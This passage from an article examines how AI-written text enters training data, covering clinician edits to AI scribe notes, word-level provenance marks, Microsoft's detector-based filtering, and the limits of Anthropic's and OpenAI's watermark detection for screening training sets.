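In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the scribe wrote 44,589 words in 248 notes. Clinicians then added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, so about 30% of the final text was theirs. Much of what they added presumably covered what the scribe had missed, which a new model would need to learn.

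Filtering out AI-scribed notes would also change whose writing remains. Trainee doctors produced 185 of the 248 notes, so the filtered dataset would underrepresent their patients. The training data might contain less AI-written text but come from a less typical set of visits.

Word-level marks could avoid this waste. During training, a model can read a passage as context without having to predict it. He and colleagues used this technique for discharge instructions. Their model read each patient's diagnoses and medications, but training scored it only on the instructions. With marks on each word, a model could read the whole Keppra line and be scored only on "500 mg". The model would learn from the clinician's correction without learning to imitate the scribe. A label on the whole note or sentence wouldn't allow this.

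### Whether AI developers read the marks

No major AI developer appears to have said publicly that it uses provenance marks to choose training data. Microsoft is unusually open about avoiding AI text, but it relies on detection. Microsoft AI reports that it pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data, used no text from language models in that stage, and tried to remove AI-generated content from its sources. According to Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, Microsoft ran its own AI-text detector, dropped the web domains the detector flagged, and made some manual checks, but gave no accuracy figure. Without one, nobody outside the company can estimate r.

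Dropping whole web domains is even coarser than dropping whole records. It suits sites that publish almost nothing but AI text, but it can't separate the human and AI passages on a medical journal's site. According to Microsoft's report, as quoted by Willison (2026), the company's main web crawl covered about 1.2 trillion pages, which explains why Microsoft would prefer a coarse filter. AI text is also no longer limited to obscure sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 27.5% of pages on the least connected domains contain it, compared with 11.6% on the most connected ones, which include those of Harvard and the European Union.

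Watermarks could in principle do better, but few people can detect them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that text from supported Claude models carries a watermark wherever people use the models. Anthropic offers detection only to organizations that qualify under the EU's code and to selected companies that must check their own Claude output, which excludes a rival developer that wants to screen a training set.

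Anthropic could run its detector on its own training data, but that would catch only Claude's text. If five companies' models each wrote a fifth of the web's AI pages, and each company could read only its own watermark, a company that removed every one of its own pages would reduce the AI share of its web data only from 24% to 20%. Shared detection, which signatories to the EU's code have promised by February 2027, would help if it were open to developers and worked on billions of pages.

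OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the company's marks as a way for people and platforms to check where content came from. OpenAI extended the marks to text in the EU in October 2026. Since July, it has let other developers build its checks into their own software, though it announced that service for images and audio.

Hospitals that train their own models can identify AI-written text more easily than companies that crawl the web, because their record systems can log which notes came from an AI scribe. He and colleagues want health systems to tag AI-generated content permanently and to set a minimum share of verified human-written notes for retraining. A hospital that adopted HL7's label could find the tagged notes with a simple search, but a missing label wouldn't show that a person wrote the note.
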